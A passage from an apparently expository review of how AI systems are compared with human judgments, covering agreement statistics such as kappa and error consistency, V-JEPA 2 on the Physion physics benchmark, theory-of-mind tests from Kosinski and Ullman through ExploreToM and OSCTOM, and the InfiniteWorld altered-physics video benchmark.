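They agree on 75 clips. The system says yes 65% of the time and the participant 70%, so if their answers were unrelated, they would agree on 0.65 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.30, or 56%, of the clips. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or 0.43. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) explains the values in between in terms of copying. If two raters say yes equally often, we would expect a kappa of 0.43 if one copied 43% of the other's answers and gave unrelated answers the rest of the time.

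Two systems can have the same accuracy but very different scores on the other measures. In this invented example, both systems give a probability of contact for each of five clips, and a probability above 0.5 counts as a yes.

| Clip | What happened | People saying yes | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contact | 95% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | Contact | 70% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | Contact | 20% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
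| 4 | No contact | 10% | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 5 | No contact | 40% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Both systems are right on four of the five clips. System A misses the third, which most people also get wrong, while System B misses the fourth, which 90% of people find easy. The correlation with people's answers is above 0.99 for System A and 0.03 for System B. Kappa with the human majority is 1 for System A and 0.29 for System B.

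Correlation can also make a system look more human than it is. If 90%, 50% and 10% of people say yes to three clips, a system that answers 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45 correlates perfectly with them, even though it is almost undecided about the first and third clips, on which 90% of people agree. To check whether the system matches the proportions, a tester has to measure the average size of the gap between its answer and the share of people who said yes.

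Kappa has a different weakness when there are only two possible answers, because two raters who are usually right will usually agree. If each is right on 75% of the clips and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 62.5%. With contact in half of the clips, that gives a kappa of about 0.25 from their accuracy alone.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, dealt with this by calculating kappa from whether each answer was right or wrong, instead of from the answers themselves. The result, which they called error consistency, is zero for the two raters above and rises only if the raters tend to fail on the same items. Geirhos and colleagues point out that sharing mistakes is necessary for sharing a strategy but doesn't prove it, since two sorting programs can use different methods and still put every list in the same order.

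### V-JEPA 2 and the human majority

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, report that the video network V-JEPA 2 was right on 73.2% of Physion clips, compared with 74.2% for people. But its answers differed from the human majority's on 26.4% of the clips, for a kappa of 0.48. When the participants were split at random into two halves, the kappa between the halves' majority answers was 0.91.

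The near-tie in accuracy also conceals large differences between kinds of scene. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Scene | V-JEPA 2 | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked objects | 75.6 | 63.8 | +11.8 |
| Containers | 80.8 | 76.0 | +4.8 |
| Stacks | 80.3 | 75.5 | +4.8 |
| Collisions | 83.8 | 80.3 | +3.5 |
| Drops | 69.7 | 74.0 | −4.3 |
| Cloth | 60.9 | 67.7 | −6.8 |
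| Dominoes | 58.2 | 68.7 | −10.5 |
| Rolling and sliding | 75.9 | 87.7 | −11.8 |

With 150 clips of each kind, a gap under about 7 points could easily come from which clips the simulator happened to produce. The three largest gaps are harder to attribute to chance, though Li and colleagues warn that some of the rolling clips are sensitive to how the scene is drawn. V-JEPA 2 would have scored well above people on a test with only linked objects and well below them on one with only dominoes.

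V-JEPA 2's answers came from probes that Li and colleagues trained on about 8,000 labelled clips from the same simulator, while people had ten practice clips. The probes were right on 90.6% of their training clips, so they had partly memorized them. The score of 73.2% therefore reflects both the network and a trained probe, and it applies to scenes like those in the training set. Bear and colleagues found that systems trained on one kind of scene did poorly on most other kinds. Physion also has no liquids, squashy materials or jointed objects.

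### Why 0.91 is too high a bar

The human figure of 0.91 comes from comparing the majority answers of two groups of about 50 people, and majorities agree far more often than individuals do. If 70% of people say yes to a clip, two people picked at random give the same answer 58% of the time, while the majorities of two groups of 50 match more than 99% of the time. *Physion* itself calculates kappa between individuals, so the two papers' figures measure different things.

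A fairer standard is how well one person agrees with the majority. Li and colleagues don't report this, but one can estimate it. The majority was wrong on about a fifth of the clips. Only 30.7% of answers on those clips were right, so the other 69.3% matched the majority. Since overall accuracy was 74.2%, people must have been right, and so agreed with the majority, on about 85% of the remaining clips. A typical participant therefore agreed with the majority on about 82% of all clips (0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 69.3%), which gives a kappa of roughly 0.64.

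V-JEPA 2, at 0.48, still agrees with the majority less than a typical person does, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 0.48 and 0.91. Removing the agreement that comes from being accurate, as Geirhos and colleagues do, lowers the estimates to about 0.27 for V-JEPA 2 and 0.49 for a typical person. Both comparisons slightly favour the network because its answer is the majority vote of eight probes.

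V-JEPA 2 and people also make different mistakes. On the clips that most people got wrong, V-JEPA 2 was right 50.4% of the time, about what guessing would produce. Any system whose mistakes differ from people's will beat them on clips chosen because people failed. The near-chance score shows that the network didn't share people's errors on these clips but couldn't predict the flukes either. If it had relied on a shortcut that gave away the outcome, it should have scored higher.

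Li and colleagues suggest that V-JEPA 2 relies on statistical regularities in the visible scene, whereas people simulate what comes next. One result supports this: V-JEPA 2 disagreed with people on only 10.5% of clips when the objects were already touching at the end of the visible part, compared with 26.8% when the viewer had to predict contact. But the 10.5% represents four disagreements in about 38 clips. Disagreement also didn't grow with how far ahead the viewer had to predict, although errors in a simulation would normally build up over time. The study is good evidence that V-JEPA 2 and people fail on different clips, but it only weakly supports this explanation of why they do.

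Among the 2021 systems that Bear and colleagues tested, the more accurate ones also made more human-like mistakes, though none matched people fully. This makes sense while systems are less accurate than people, because most of their remaining errors are on items that people get right. Once a system matches the human majority, it can improve only on items that most people get wrong, and each improvement reduces its agreement with them.

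A more recent test of object recognition is consistent with this. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) showed black silhouettes to 45 vision models, including recent closed ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Thirty-four were more accurate than the human observers, but only four, led by Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.49, the average error consistency between two people. These four show that a system can be more accurate than people and still tend to fail on the same images. The ranking of individual models is uncertain because the test used only 80 silhouettes.

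### Human-level and human-like

V-JEPA 2 illustrates the distinction that Ying and colleagues draw between human-level and human-like systems in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*. A human-level system does as well as people on a task, while a human-like system gives a similar spread of answers to people's, is unsure about similar things and makes similar mistakes, and a system can be either one without being the other.

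A benchmark's official labels may not match what people think. Ying and colleagues took 30 items from each of the nine benchmarks and asked people to answer with sliders from 0 to 100. They counted an answer as agreeing with the official label if it fell on the same side of the scale or, where there were several options, if the person rated the official one highest. Agreement averaged 69.7%. It was highest for simple ethical questions (88%) and for BigToM, a set of stories about what characters believe and do (82%), and lowest for ambiguous social stories (53%, with four options) and for judging whether a remark is supportive (45%).

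Ying and colleagues divided that scale into three parts, so a slider set at random would match the label about a third of the time. The 45% is therefore above chance, although they put chance at 50% and describe the result as below it. Even so, some of the labels look wrong. For example, a comment that there is nothing wrong with discussing a woman's art is labeled "unsupportive", yet people rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average.

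An average of 69.7% could mean that every label matches the majority view, or that about 30% of the labels are wrong. The first would be true if seven people in ten accepted the label on every item, and the second if everyone accepted the same seven labels in ten and rejected the rest. Distinguishing these cases requires the answers to each item.

Ying and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims to measure human-likeness should:

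1. use answers from real people, and enough of them, as the standard
2. compare the system's spread of answers with the spread across a population, instead of reducing people's answers to a majority vote
3. record how strongly each person holds an answer and how confident they are in it
4. start from a theory of the ability being tested and of its parts, since psychologists have used 220 different measures of theory of mind while many AI benchmarks rely on false-belief stories alone
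5. use richer tasks that resemble real situations, including ambiguous ones

The second and third recommendations address different kinds of disagreement. When half of the participants say yes, everyone may be unsure, or two groups may be certain of opposite answers. Ying and colleagues cite a famous photograph of a dress that some people firmly see in one pair of colours and others in another. In their own data, people rating irony and fantasy stories were also sometimes split, with high confidence on both sides. Physion's yes-or-no answers can't distinguish the two cases.

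People's answers may also vary because the question is ambiguous. They might disagree about whether a mug will fall because the outcome is uncertain, or because some of them count tipping over on the tray as falling. A system that reproduced the second kind of disagreement would be copying confusion about a word, so testers need to find out which kind they have.

### When agreement with people is the wrong standard

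A self-driving car behind a truck with a loose ladder needs to predict whether the ladder will slide off, regardless of what most people would guess. Ying and colleagues accept that copying human mistakes can be harmful where there is a correct answer, as in predicting protein structure. They defend human-likeness for other purposes, such as working with people, simulating them, and judging qualities like humour or supportiveness, which have no correct answer independent of people. The car might also need to predict that a pedestrian will misjudge the ladder.

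For physical scenes, testers could often measure both the probability of an outcome and the share of people who say it will happen. *Physion* records a single outcome for each clip, but a simulator can run the same scene many times with slightly different starting positions. If the objects touch in 60 runs out of 100, then 60% is a better answer than yes or no. Comparing a system's answers with these two figures would show whether its uncertainty matches the simulated probability, people's judgments, both or neither.

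*Physion*'s "human" scores come only from native English speakers, whose judgments may not represent those of people elsewhere. This probably matters less for rolling balls than for moral questions, where values differ between cultures, but finding out how much less would require testing other groups. Ying and colleagues reply that a benchmark should state which population it is meant to represent, which makes its claim more accurate but doesn't broaden the sample.

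Matching the spread of answers on every item is not enough either. Suppose half of a population judges actions by their consequences and half by fixed rules. A system that picked one view at random for each question would reproduce the population's percentages, but its answers would contradict each other in a way that few people's do. Ying and colleagues therefore propose that a system asked to answer as a particular person should be consistent in the way that person is, and that the population's spread should come from combining many such answers.

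Noise in human data limits how well even a perfect model can score. If the true share of people who would say yes is 50%, a sample of 100 people will typically miss it by about 5 percentage points, and a sample of 10 by about 16. Ying and colleagues collected an average of about 10 ratings per item and four for each ambiguous story, too few to show reliably how people's answers are distributed.

Researchers can estimate this limit by comparing people with each other. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026), 20 people judged the goals of animated agents in each video, and the average answers of two random halves correlated at 0.92. A standard correction for the small size of the halves implies that a model that predicted the true averages exactly would reach about 0.98. A model that scored 0.95 would have little room to improve, but noise in people's judgments couldn't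 explain a score as low as 0.70.

The number of scenarios matters as well as the number of people. Klein and colleagues calculate that with 400 items, the margin of error for kappa can span 0.2 in total, and found that many published differences between vision models were too small to be reliable. Li and colleagues' margin for V-JEPA 2, 0.44 to 0.49, accounts for variation in which participants and probes were chosen, but not in which clips were. Using a different 1,200 clips from the same simulator could move V-JEPA 2's kappa by about 0.05 in either direction.

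All of this makes human data more expensive than an answer key, but the cost is still modest. *Physion* paid 800 participants $4 each, or $3,200 in total, which is less than three cents per answer. At that rate, 100 answers to each of 10,000 clips would cost about $27,000. The harder problem is that testers have to recruit people again for every new set of scenarios, whereas a simulator can supply the true outcomes.

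## False-belief stories altered by hand and by search

A program can also supply the right answers for stories about what people believe, as long as it keeps track of who saw what. Researchers began building such programs in earnest after a 2023 dispute over whether language models understood false beliefs. Both sides in that dispute relied on stories written by hand.

### A bag of popcorn

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave several models 40 false-belief tasks of the kind psychologists use with children. Models from before 2020 solved almost none of them. The first version of GPT-3 solved about 40%, like a child of three and a half, and a version from January 2022 solved 70%, like a six-year-old. The newest model, GPT-3.5, did about as well as nine-year-olds. Kosinski concluded that either these models have a theory of mind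 or the tests that psychologists have used for decades don't measure it.

One of the stories went roughly like this:

*Sam comes across an unfamiliar bag. It holds popcorn and no chocolate, but the label says "chocolate". Sam can't see inside. She reads the label.*

GPT-3.5 then had to continue the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of". It gave "chocolate", the correct answer, a probability of 99%. When the sentence was about Sam opening the bag and looking inside, it gave "popcorn" a probability of 100%. So it seemed to distinguish Sam's belief from what was actually in the bag.

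Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed the bag:

*Sam comes across an unfamiliar bag. It holds popcorn and no chocolate, but the label says "chocolate". The bag is clear plastic, so its contents are in plain view. Sam reads the label.*

In the altered story, Sam can see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a 95% probability. Three other changes to the story also left its answer almost the same. The table shows the percentage probability it gave each word.

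| Change to the story | Chocolate | Popcorn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0 |
| The bag is transparent | 95 | 0 |
| Sam can't read | 98 | 0 |
| A friend has told Sam it's popcorn, and she believes the friend | 97 | 2 |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87 | 10 |

The failure with the transparent bag was partial. When the story said that Sam was delighted to have found the bag, and GPT-3.5 had to complete a sentence about what she loves eating, it preferred "popcorn", at 58%. Ullman had first reported "chocolate" here too, but later found that an extra space before one of the sentences had caused that answer. Removing the space changed the model's preference to popcorn, though it wouldn't change a person's view of what Sam believes.

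Ullman also altered a story like the one about Sally's marble. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves it to a box and leaves, and both come back. When asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 assigned a 99% probability to "basket", although Mark himself had put the cat in the box. Even simply assuming that people look for things where they left them would give the right answer here. Ullman suggested that the model had seen so many such stories that it had learned a different pattern, in which people look wherever the object isn't.

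### How much one failure should count

Ullman used an example from arithmetic to argue that a few odd failures can outweigh a model's dozens of successes. Suppose a machine gets 100 easy multiplications right, such as 3 × 7, but can't do 213 × 261. Its average is above 99%, but it would be wrong to say that it has almost learned to multiply, because a general method would work for the larger numbers too. The failure suggests that the machine memorized the easy answers.

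Bayes' rule shows when this argument works. Suppose a system is equally likely to understand beliefs or to just go by the label. Both explanations predict success on the ordinary stories, so any number of successes leaves the odds even. But if a system that goes by the label fails a story with a transparent bag 95% of the time, and one that understands beliefs fails it 5% of the time, then a single failure raises the probability that the system goes by the label from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05), or 95%.

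If those who understand beliefs get the altered story wrong 30% of the time rather than 5%, the same failure raises the probability to only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30), or 76%. Ullman assumed that people would find the altered stories easy but didn't test any people. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) withdrew that assumption in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. They cite an experiment from *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* in which people also did worse on altered stories, though still much better than the models. That paper compared models with 1,907 people and found that GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs. Hu and colleagues recommend measuring human performance whenever possible.

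They also point out that an altered story may test something besides theory of mind. To answer the transparent-bag story correctly, a system has to interpret the word "transparent" and connect it to what Sam can see. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the story a little at a time to find the step that models were missing. They found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognizes what is in it. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), stating this explicitly removes many of the errors.

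This diagnosis is plausible, but it only partly excuses the models' failures. The model of the student looking for lunch also inferred beliefs from what the student could see. A system that can't do this unprompted lacks part of folk psychology, even if it handles beliefs well once someone states them.

The wording of a story can also mislead. People watching a scene choose what to attend to, but readers assume that a writer mentions things for a reason. If a story says that Sam reads the label on a transparent bag, readers may suppose that the label matters. Hu and colleagues give a version in which Sam also can't smell or taste what is in the bag, which suggests even more strongly that she must rely on the label.

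Correct answers can mislead too. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model asked where Anne will look may correctly answer "the kitchen" simply because forks are usually there. Hu and colleagues think much of the dispute over whether models have a theory of mind comes from two meanings of "having" one. Researchers who say models have one usually mean that the models give the same answers as people, while those who deny it usually mean that the models don't reach those answers in the same way.

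Kosinski's later paper, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), came closer to meeting Ullman's standard. Each task combined a false-belief story with three similar stories in which the character isn't mistaken, plus reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to solve the task, so it couldn't succeed by always answering that the character is mistaken. GPT-3.5, which had earlier seemed comparable to a nine-year-old, solved 20% of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 75%, the same share as six-year-olds.

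This way of scoring gives a single failure a lot of weight. Kosinski used 640 prompts for the 40 tasks, or 16 per task. If a model had an independent 98% chance of getting each prompt right, it would solve only 0.98^16, or 72%, of the tasks. GPT-4's 75% could therefore mean that it got nearly every prompt right, or that it got every prompt right in three-quarters of the tasks and did badly on the rest.

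Ullman expected later models to pass both the original stories and the altered ones. Ullman argued that we could still doubt that these models had a theory of mind without giving up the tests for children because, as with Block's machine, we judge a mind partly by what we know of how it works. Ullman also decided against publishing a program that generates altered stories, since future models could train on its output and learn to pass without learning to reason about beliefs. Hu and colleagues call a version of this "training away", in which a company updates its model on the items it failed. Performance improves, but the model may only be adding entries to a table. They suggest testing openly available models, which their makers can't change between tests.

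### A program that keeps track of beliefs

Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, built a scenario generator anyway. They called it ExploreToM, and it works in several stages. A language model first suggests a setting, with some characters, one or two rooms, an object to move, containers that hide it and topics to talk about. The program then builds a plot from a small set of actions. Characters can:

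- enter or leave a room
- move an object to another container or another room
- change an object, for example by salting an apple
- tell someone about a change, privately or in front of everyone in the room
- chat about a topic, again privately or publicly

Someone may also watch an action in secret, or be too distracted to notice it. Every action has conditions. For example, Charles can't enter the kitchen if he is already there. Sclar and colleagues had to program each type of action by hand, but one type can cover many events. Peeling an apple and dipping it in chocolate both change how it looks, so they have the same effect on what people believe.

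After each action, a part of the program called the tracker updates its records of what is true, what each person believes, and what each person thinks every other person believes. Under the main rule, everyone in the room learns what happened and knows that the others there learned it too, while everyone else keeps their earlier beliefs.

In one of the published stories, David and Sarah are in a study with a prototype when four things happen. The table shows the tracker's records after each one.

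| Action | In the study | Prototype is in the | David would look in the | Sarah would look in the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah puts the prototype in a filing cabinet | David, Sarah | cabinet | cabinet | cabinet |
| David leaves | Sarah | cabinet | cabinet | cabinet |
| Mark enters | Sarah, Mark | cabinet | cabinet | cabinet |
| Mark moves the prototype to a wooden chest | Sarah, Mark | chest | cabinet | chest |

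After the last action, David has a false belief about where the prototype is, because he left before Mark moved it. Sarah stayed and saw David leave, so she knows that he would look in the cabinet. David thinks that Sarah would look there too, since he has no reason to suppose that anything has changed.

The program turns these records into questions and answers by filling in templates, without a language model. Some questions are about a person's belief ("In which container will Sarah search for the prototype?"). Psychologists call this a first-order belief, and they call a belief about someone else's belief a second-order belief. Other questions are about the facts, such as where the prototype was before Mark moved it.

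GPT-4o answered correctly that David would look in the cabinet and Mark in the chest. But it said Sarah would look in the cabinet, although she was in the room when Mark moved the prototype. As in the error with the cat, the model attributed a false belief to someone who knew the truth.

### Searching for stories that a model gets wrong

Most plots that the program could build would be easy, so Sclar and colleagues had it look for hard ones with A*, a search method best known for finding short routes on maps. It starts with a few actions and then repeatedly extends whichever unfinished story has the lowest value of

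f = g + h

For a route, g is the distance covered so far and h is an estimate of the distance left. In ExploreToM, g is the target model's accuracy on all the questions about the story so far, so the search favours stories that the model is already getting wrong. The other term steers it towards stories that meet the tester's conditions, such as having exactly three people and two moves of an object:

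h = α × (1 − share of random continuations that meet the conditions)

Sclar and colleagues set α to 0.1 and tried 50 continuations each time. Suppose the model gets 6 of 20 questions right on one unfinished story, and 10 of the 50 continuations meet the conditions. Then f is 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.38. On another story, the model gets 7 of 20 right, but 45 continuations meet the conditions, so f is 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.36. The program extends the second story, even though the model does slightly better on it, because that story is more likely to meet the conditions once it is finished.

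The program adds three actions at a time, up to 15, and can evaluate up to 50 unfinished stories in each search. It is not guaranteed to find the hardest story, because it looks at only some of the possible continuations and because a model's accuracy can rise or fall as a story gets longer, unlike the distance covered on a route, which can only grow.

The search also seems to add little. When Sclar and colleagues instead generated stories at random with the same budget and kept the hardest, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy was only two percentage points higher, and the stories were 1.6 actions longer on average. So the low scores come mainly from choosing stories by difficulty.

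### What the searches found in 2024

Sclar and colleagues ran searches against three models, using nine sets of allowed actions, each with and without secret watching and distraction. They collected 90 stories per model for each of the 18 combinations. GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about first-order beliefs ranged from 9% to 77%, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 0% to 75%. The table gives the percentages for six of the nine sets, all of which also allow entering and leaving.

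| Allowed actions | Llama | Llama, with secret watching | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, with secret watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an object to a container | 18 | 0 | 40 | 25 |
| Changing an object | 27 | 24 | 25 | 24 |
| Moving an object between containers and rooms | 11 | 10 | 9 | 16 |
| Moving an object to a container and telling people | 6 | 7 | 29 | 25 |
| Private chats | 75 | 66 | 77 | 59 |
| Public chats | 60 | 55 | 49 | 47 |

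These figures come from stories chosen because the same models failed them, so they don't mean that GPT-4o misunderstood most stories about moving objects. GPT-4o averaged 38% across the 18 combinations but scored 61% on a sample of questions that included second-order beliefs, which the search hadn't targeted. Second-order questions are usually harder, so the selection probably explains much of the difference.

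The failures also depended on the style of the stories. The stories in the table are bare lists of actions. When a language model rewrote them as ordinary prose, Llama's accuracy rose by an average of 12 percentage points, to 61%. Sclar and colleagues explain that the rewriting sometimes made the characters' knowledge more explicit.

The most surprising result concerns questions that don't seem to need a theory of mind at all. Sclar and colleagues call a question interesting if the answer depends on which character it is about, such as where David or Sarah would look. On uninteresting questions, where every character would give the same answer, the models did worse:

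| | Interesting questions | Uninteresting questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 49% | 31% |
| Mixtral | 45% | 26% |

Sclar and colleagues conclude that the models were bad at state tracking, the basic skill of remembering what is where as a story goes on. If so, a wrong answer to a false-belief question doesn't show that a model misunderstands belief, because it may only have lost track of where an object was.

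The same figures could also come from a model that has learned to expect a mistaken character in every story. Many of the uninteresting questions are about what someone believes when everyone is well informed, and such a model would get these wrong even if it tracked the objects perfectly. GPT-4o's answer about Sarah looks like this kind of mistake. A tester could check which explanation is right by asking where the prototype is before asking where anybody would look for it. A model that gets only the first question right hasn't lost track of the prototype.

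### Training on the generated stories

Sclar and colleagues also trained a model on the output, which Ullman had worried about. They used 79,700 questions with their stories and answers to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. Its score rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi, an older set of computer-generated stories like Sally's, and from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM, which asks about beliefs about beliefs. It also did well on generated stories with more people and actions than those it had trained on, which is better evidence of a general method than the ToMi score is.

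The gains shrank as the tests became less like the training stories. The model gained six points on BigToM, a set of stories written by a language model, and nothing on FANToM, a set of conversations that some characters partly miss. Sclar and colleagues think the model didn't improve on FANToM because its conversations are far longer than anything in the training data. They may well be right, but then the 27-point gain on ToMi mostly shows that the model had learned to handle stories of that type.

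### Random samples and searches

Suppose a system correctly answers 970 of 1,000 randomly drawn stories. We can estimate that it fails on about 3% of stories from the same scenario distribution, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. If a tester then makes a new test out of the 30 failures, the system will score 0% on it. Both scores are correct, but only the random sample estimates how often the system fails. An adversarial search finds particular stories that it fails on.

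The 30 failures can be more useful than the 97% pass rate. If 40 of the 1,000 stories involve someone watching in secret, and 28 of the failures are among those 40, the system fails on 70% of stories with a secret watcher and about 0.2% of the rest.

But the 0% can't be used to rank systems. A second system that also gets 97% right, but fails on 30 other stories, will score 100% on the test made from the first one's failures. The same would be true of a newer version of the first system, so a perfect score on an old model's failures doesn't prove progress. In practice, different models' failures overlap. GPT-4o scored 68% on stories that Sclar and colleagues had selected to be hard for Llama, and 61% on stories selected to be hard for GPT-4o itself.

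Most randomly sampled stories hardly test understanding of beliefs. Sclar and colleagues generated random stories in which two to four people come and go and move an object two to four times. Depending on the numbers of people and moves, only 13% to 32% of the stories contained even one interesting question, and only 5% to 9% of the questions had an answer that differed from the facts. A system that always reported the object's real location would therefore score between 91% and 95%. A tester can avoid this without a search by randomly sampling only questions whose answers differ from the facts. But the tester has to know in advance that this feature matters, whereas a search may find features nobody had thought of.

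### Why people should read the searched stories too

The system's failures would be strong evidence that its understanding differs from ours if people got 29 of the 30 stories right, but weak evidence if people also got most of them wrong. One reason to check how people do is that, in experiments on physical reasoning, an adversarial search found scenes that people misjudged more often than not.

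A search for failures also collects correct answers that the answer key wrongly marks as failures. Suppose the key is wrong for 10 of the 1,000 stories and the system answers those 10 correctly. Then only 20 of its 30 apparent failures are real. A better system with five real failures would have 15 apparent ones, two-thirds of them due to mistakes in the key. A searched test therefore needs more human checking as systems improve.

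The only human check in Sclar and colleagues' study was of this kind. On 100 questions about 12 of the stories found by search, human answers matched the program's 99% of the time, and 89% of the time for the prose versions. A faulty answer key is therefore unlikely to explain the models' low scores on the bare lists, and the check shows that a careful reader can get such stories right. But it doesn't show how ordinary participants would do, which a comparison with people requires. The study also didn't search for stories that people get wrong and models get right, so it could find differences in only one direction.

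### Models and tests in 2026

Most published scores for newer models come from fixed sets of questions. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 11,117 questions from nine such sets. One set was CogToM, a multiple-choice test from January 2026 that covers many kinds of mental state. GPT-5.6-Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model but not one of the company's strongest, scored 81.5% on CogToM, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 77.7%. But a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 78.1%, and its average over all nine sets was 71.6%, slightly higher than Luna's 70.9%.

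The models probably did improve in those three years, but two things may have hidden it. The models had to answer by choosing an option, which may have given the newer ones little chance to reason, and GPT-3.5 may have been trained on some of the older questions. Luna also scored 71% on ToMi, well below the 95% that the small model reached after training on ExploreToM's stories, though the two were tested on different selections of ToMi's questions. Training on similar stories may therefore matter more for that score than general ability.

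Matthew Riemer and colleagues went further and called theory-of-mind benchmarks "broken" for language models in the title of a position paper. Other researchers group their work with studies of whether a model can use what it infers about a person's mind to predict what they will do. Chung and colleagues' results give some support to the complaint that ordinary questions don't test this ability. Luna answered 85% of BigToM questions correctly but only 50% of SimpleToM questions, which is no better than guessing because each question has two options. SimpleToM asks separately what people know, what they will do, and whether their behaviour makes sense.

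*OSCTOM* (Srishty, Sakkhi and colleagues, May 2026) is a story generator and the most direct successor to ExploreToM. It adds actions such as lying, watching through a one-way mirror and getting someone to pass on a lie, and it tracks beliefs about beliefs up to four levels deep. It replaces A* with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high reward. The reward comes from six small networks that rate a story's complexity in under 50 milliseconds, compared with about 14 seconds for a large language model.

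The new generator is fast, but it looks for stories that its six networks score as complex, whereas ExploreToM measures whether the target model fails. Srishty and colleagues acknowledge that the high-scoring stories might be complicated in form without requiring much reasoning.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 15,000 of the stories and report 76% on FANToM, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on ExploreToM's data. Most of that gap must come from different scoring, because Llama-3.1-8B without such training gets 66% in their results and 0.3% in those of Sclar and colleagues. The real gain from the training is probably closer to 10 points. Their model scored 79.5% on ToMi but did slightly worse on Hi-ToM than Llama without the training. They tested no model with more than 32 billion parameters, so their results can't show whether the strongest models would fail these stories.

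Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested larger models from 2025 on stories built with ExploreToM's method but without its search. A model passed an item only if it answered every question about the story correctly. On 440 items involving false beliefs, GPT-5 passed 77%, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each passed 81%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 84%. Two older and smaller Claude models passed 10% or less. The stronger models' scores are far above most of GPT-4o's in 2024, but Slater and colleagues caution that the improvement may come partly from omitting the search, and they suggest running one on their own stories next.

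In a reversed version of each item, the model didn't read a story but had to bring about a given set of beliefs by moving objects and directing people in and out of rooms, as if it had to make Sally wrong about where her marble was. GPT-5 succeeded on 80% of the false-belief items and was the only model to do better than people. The human participants did this version but didn't answer the story questions. They used a click-and-drag display and had first passed two simple screening tasks, so they don't quite represent the general public.

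GPT-5 failed the questions on 102 items and the arranging task on 90. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, it would be expected to fail both on about 21 items, and it failed both on 28. Failure on one version was therefore a weak predictor of failure on the other, even though both concerned the same beliefs. Ullman's multiplication argument rests on the assumption that a failure exposes a missing method, so the system will fail again wherever it needs that method. Most of GPT-5's failures were not of that kind, so each should be given less weight than GPT-3.5's trouble with the bag of popcorn, which recurred in one altered story after another.

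## InfiniteWorld and what a scenario generator leaves out

A program that generates physical scenes can change the laws of motion as easily as the position of a ball. *InfiniteWorld* (Zhang, Cheng and Peng, 2026) uses such changes to test whether models that answer questions about videos rely on the video or on prior knowledge of physics. In one scene, each bounce of a ball is 1.69 times as high as the one before, so an answer based on the prior knowledge that bounces get lower would be wrong.

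### From six factors to an answer key

The simulator has six factors that can differ from their normal values on Earth:

- the direction of gravity
- the strength of gravity
- friction
- restitution, which is the speed at which an object leaves a collision divided by the speed at which it arrived
- air dissipation, a drag that increases with speed
- chiral deflection, a sideways push whose direction depends on which way the object is moving

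Some scenes have ordinary physics, some have one altered factor, and some have one of seven pairs. The program makes each scene and its questions in five steps:

1. It takes a setting of the factors and a random seed, which determines the layout and how the objects start to move.
2. A physics engine runs the scene and records both a video and the exact path of the moving object.
3. The program discards scenes in which the object falls off the floor, barely moves or is hard to see. Where it can, it also estimates the altered factor from the recorded path and compares the result with the setting. For gravity, the two usually have to agree within 12%.
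4. An AI video model repaints each accepted video in a different visual style.
5. The program works out the answers from the settings and the recorded path, and stores them separately from the questions.

For the bouncing ball, the program squares the restitution, because the height a ball reaches is proportional to the square of its speed as it leaves the floor. A restitution of 1.3 gives a height ratio of 1.69.

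The result was 3,382 videos and 15,229 questions. Zhang and colleagues asked the models every question without the video, with 12 of its frames in order, and with the same frames shuffled. They then repeated both video versions with the repainted frames. Of the 17 models tested on the full set, 16 did better with the ordered frames than with text alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol improved most, from 36.7% to 55.9%. Shuffling the frames lowered its score to 43.8%, so nearly two-thirds of the gain depended on their order.

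The table shows Sol's percentages for each task. The last column gives the score of a simple rule that ignores the video, such as always answering "about the same height".

| Task | Questions | Text only | With video | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which factor has changed, if any? | 6,764 | 27.3 | 51.4 | – |
| Is the object higher or lower half a second later? | 3,024 | 32.5 | 46.5 | 47.1 |
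| How do its height or distance compare with ordinary physics? | 2,715 | 51.9 | 68.7 | 58.9 |
| Does a third video have the same physics as two others? | 1,496 | 49.7 | 75.6 | – |
| What is the bounce ratio, or a measure of gravity? | 1,230 | 49.0 | 51.6 | 58.4 |

Zhang and colleagues chose these rules after looking at the answers, so no model could have known to use them. Even so, it is hard to credit Sol with much understanding on two tasks where it did worse than a fixed answer. The questions about height may also be unfair, because they refer to exact times and the frames have no time stamps. Zhang and colleagues report no human scores, which would have shown how much of the difficulty comes from the questions.

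### Recalling physics or running a model

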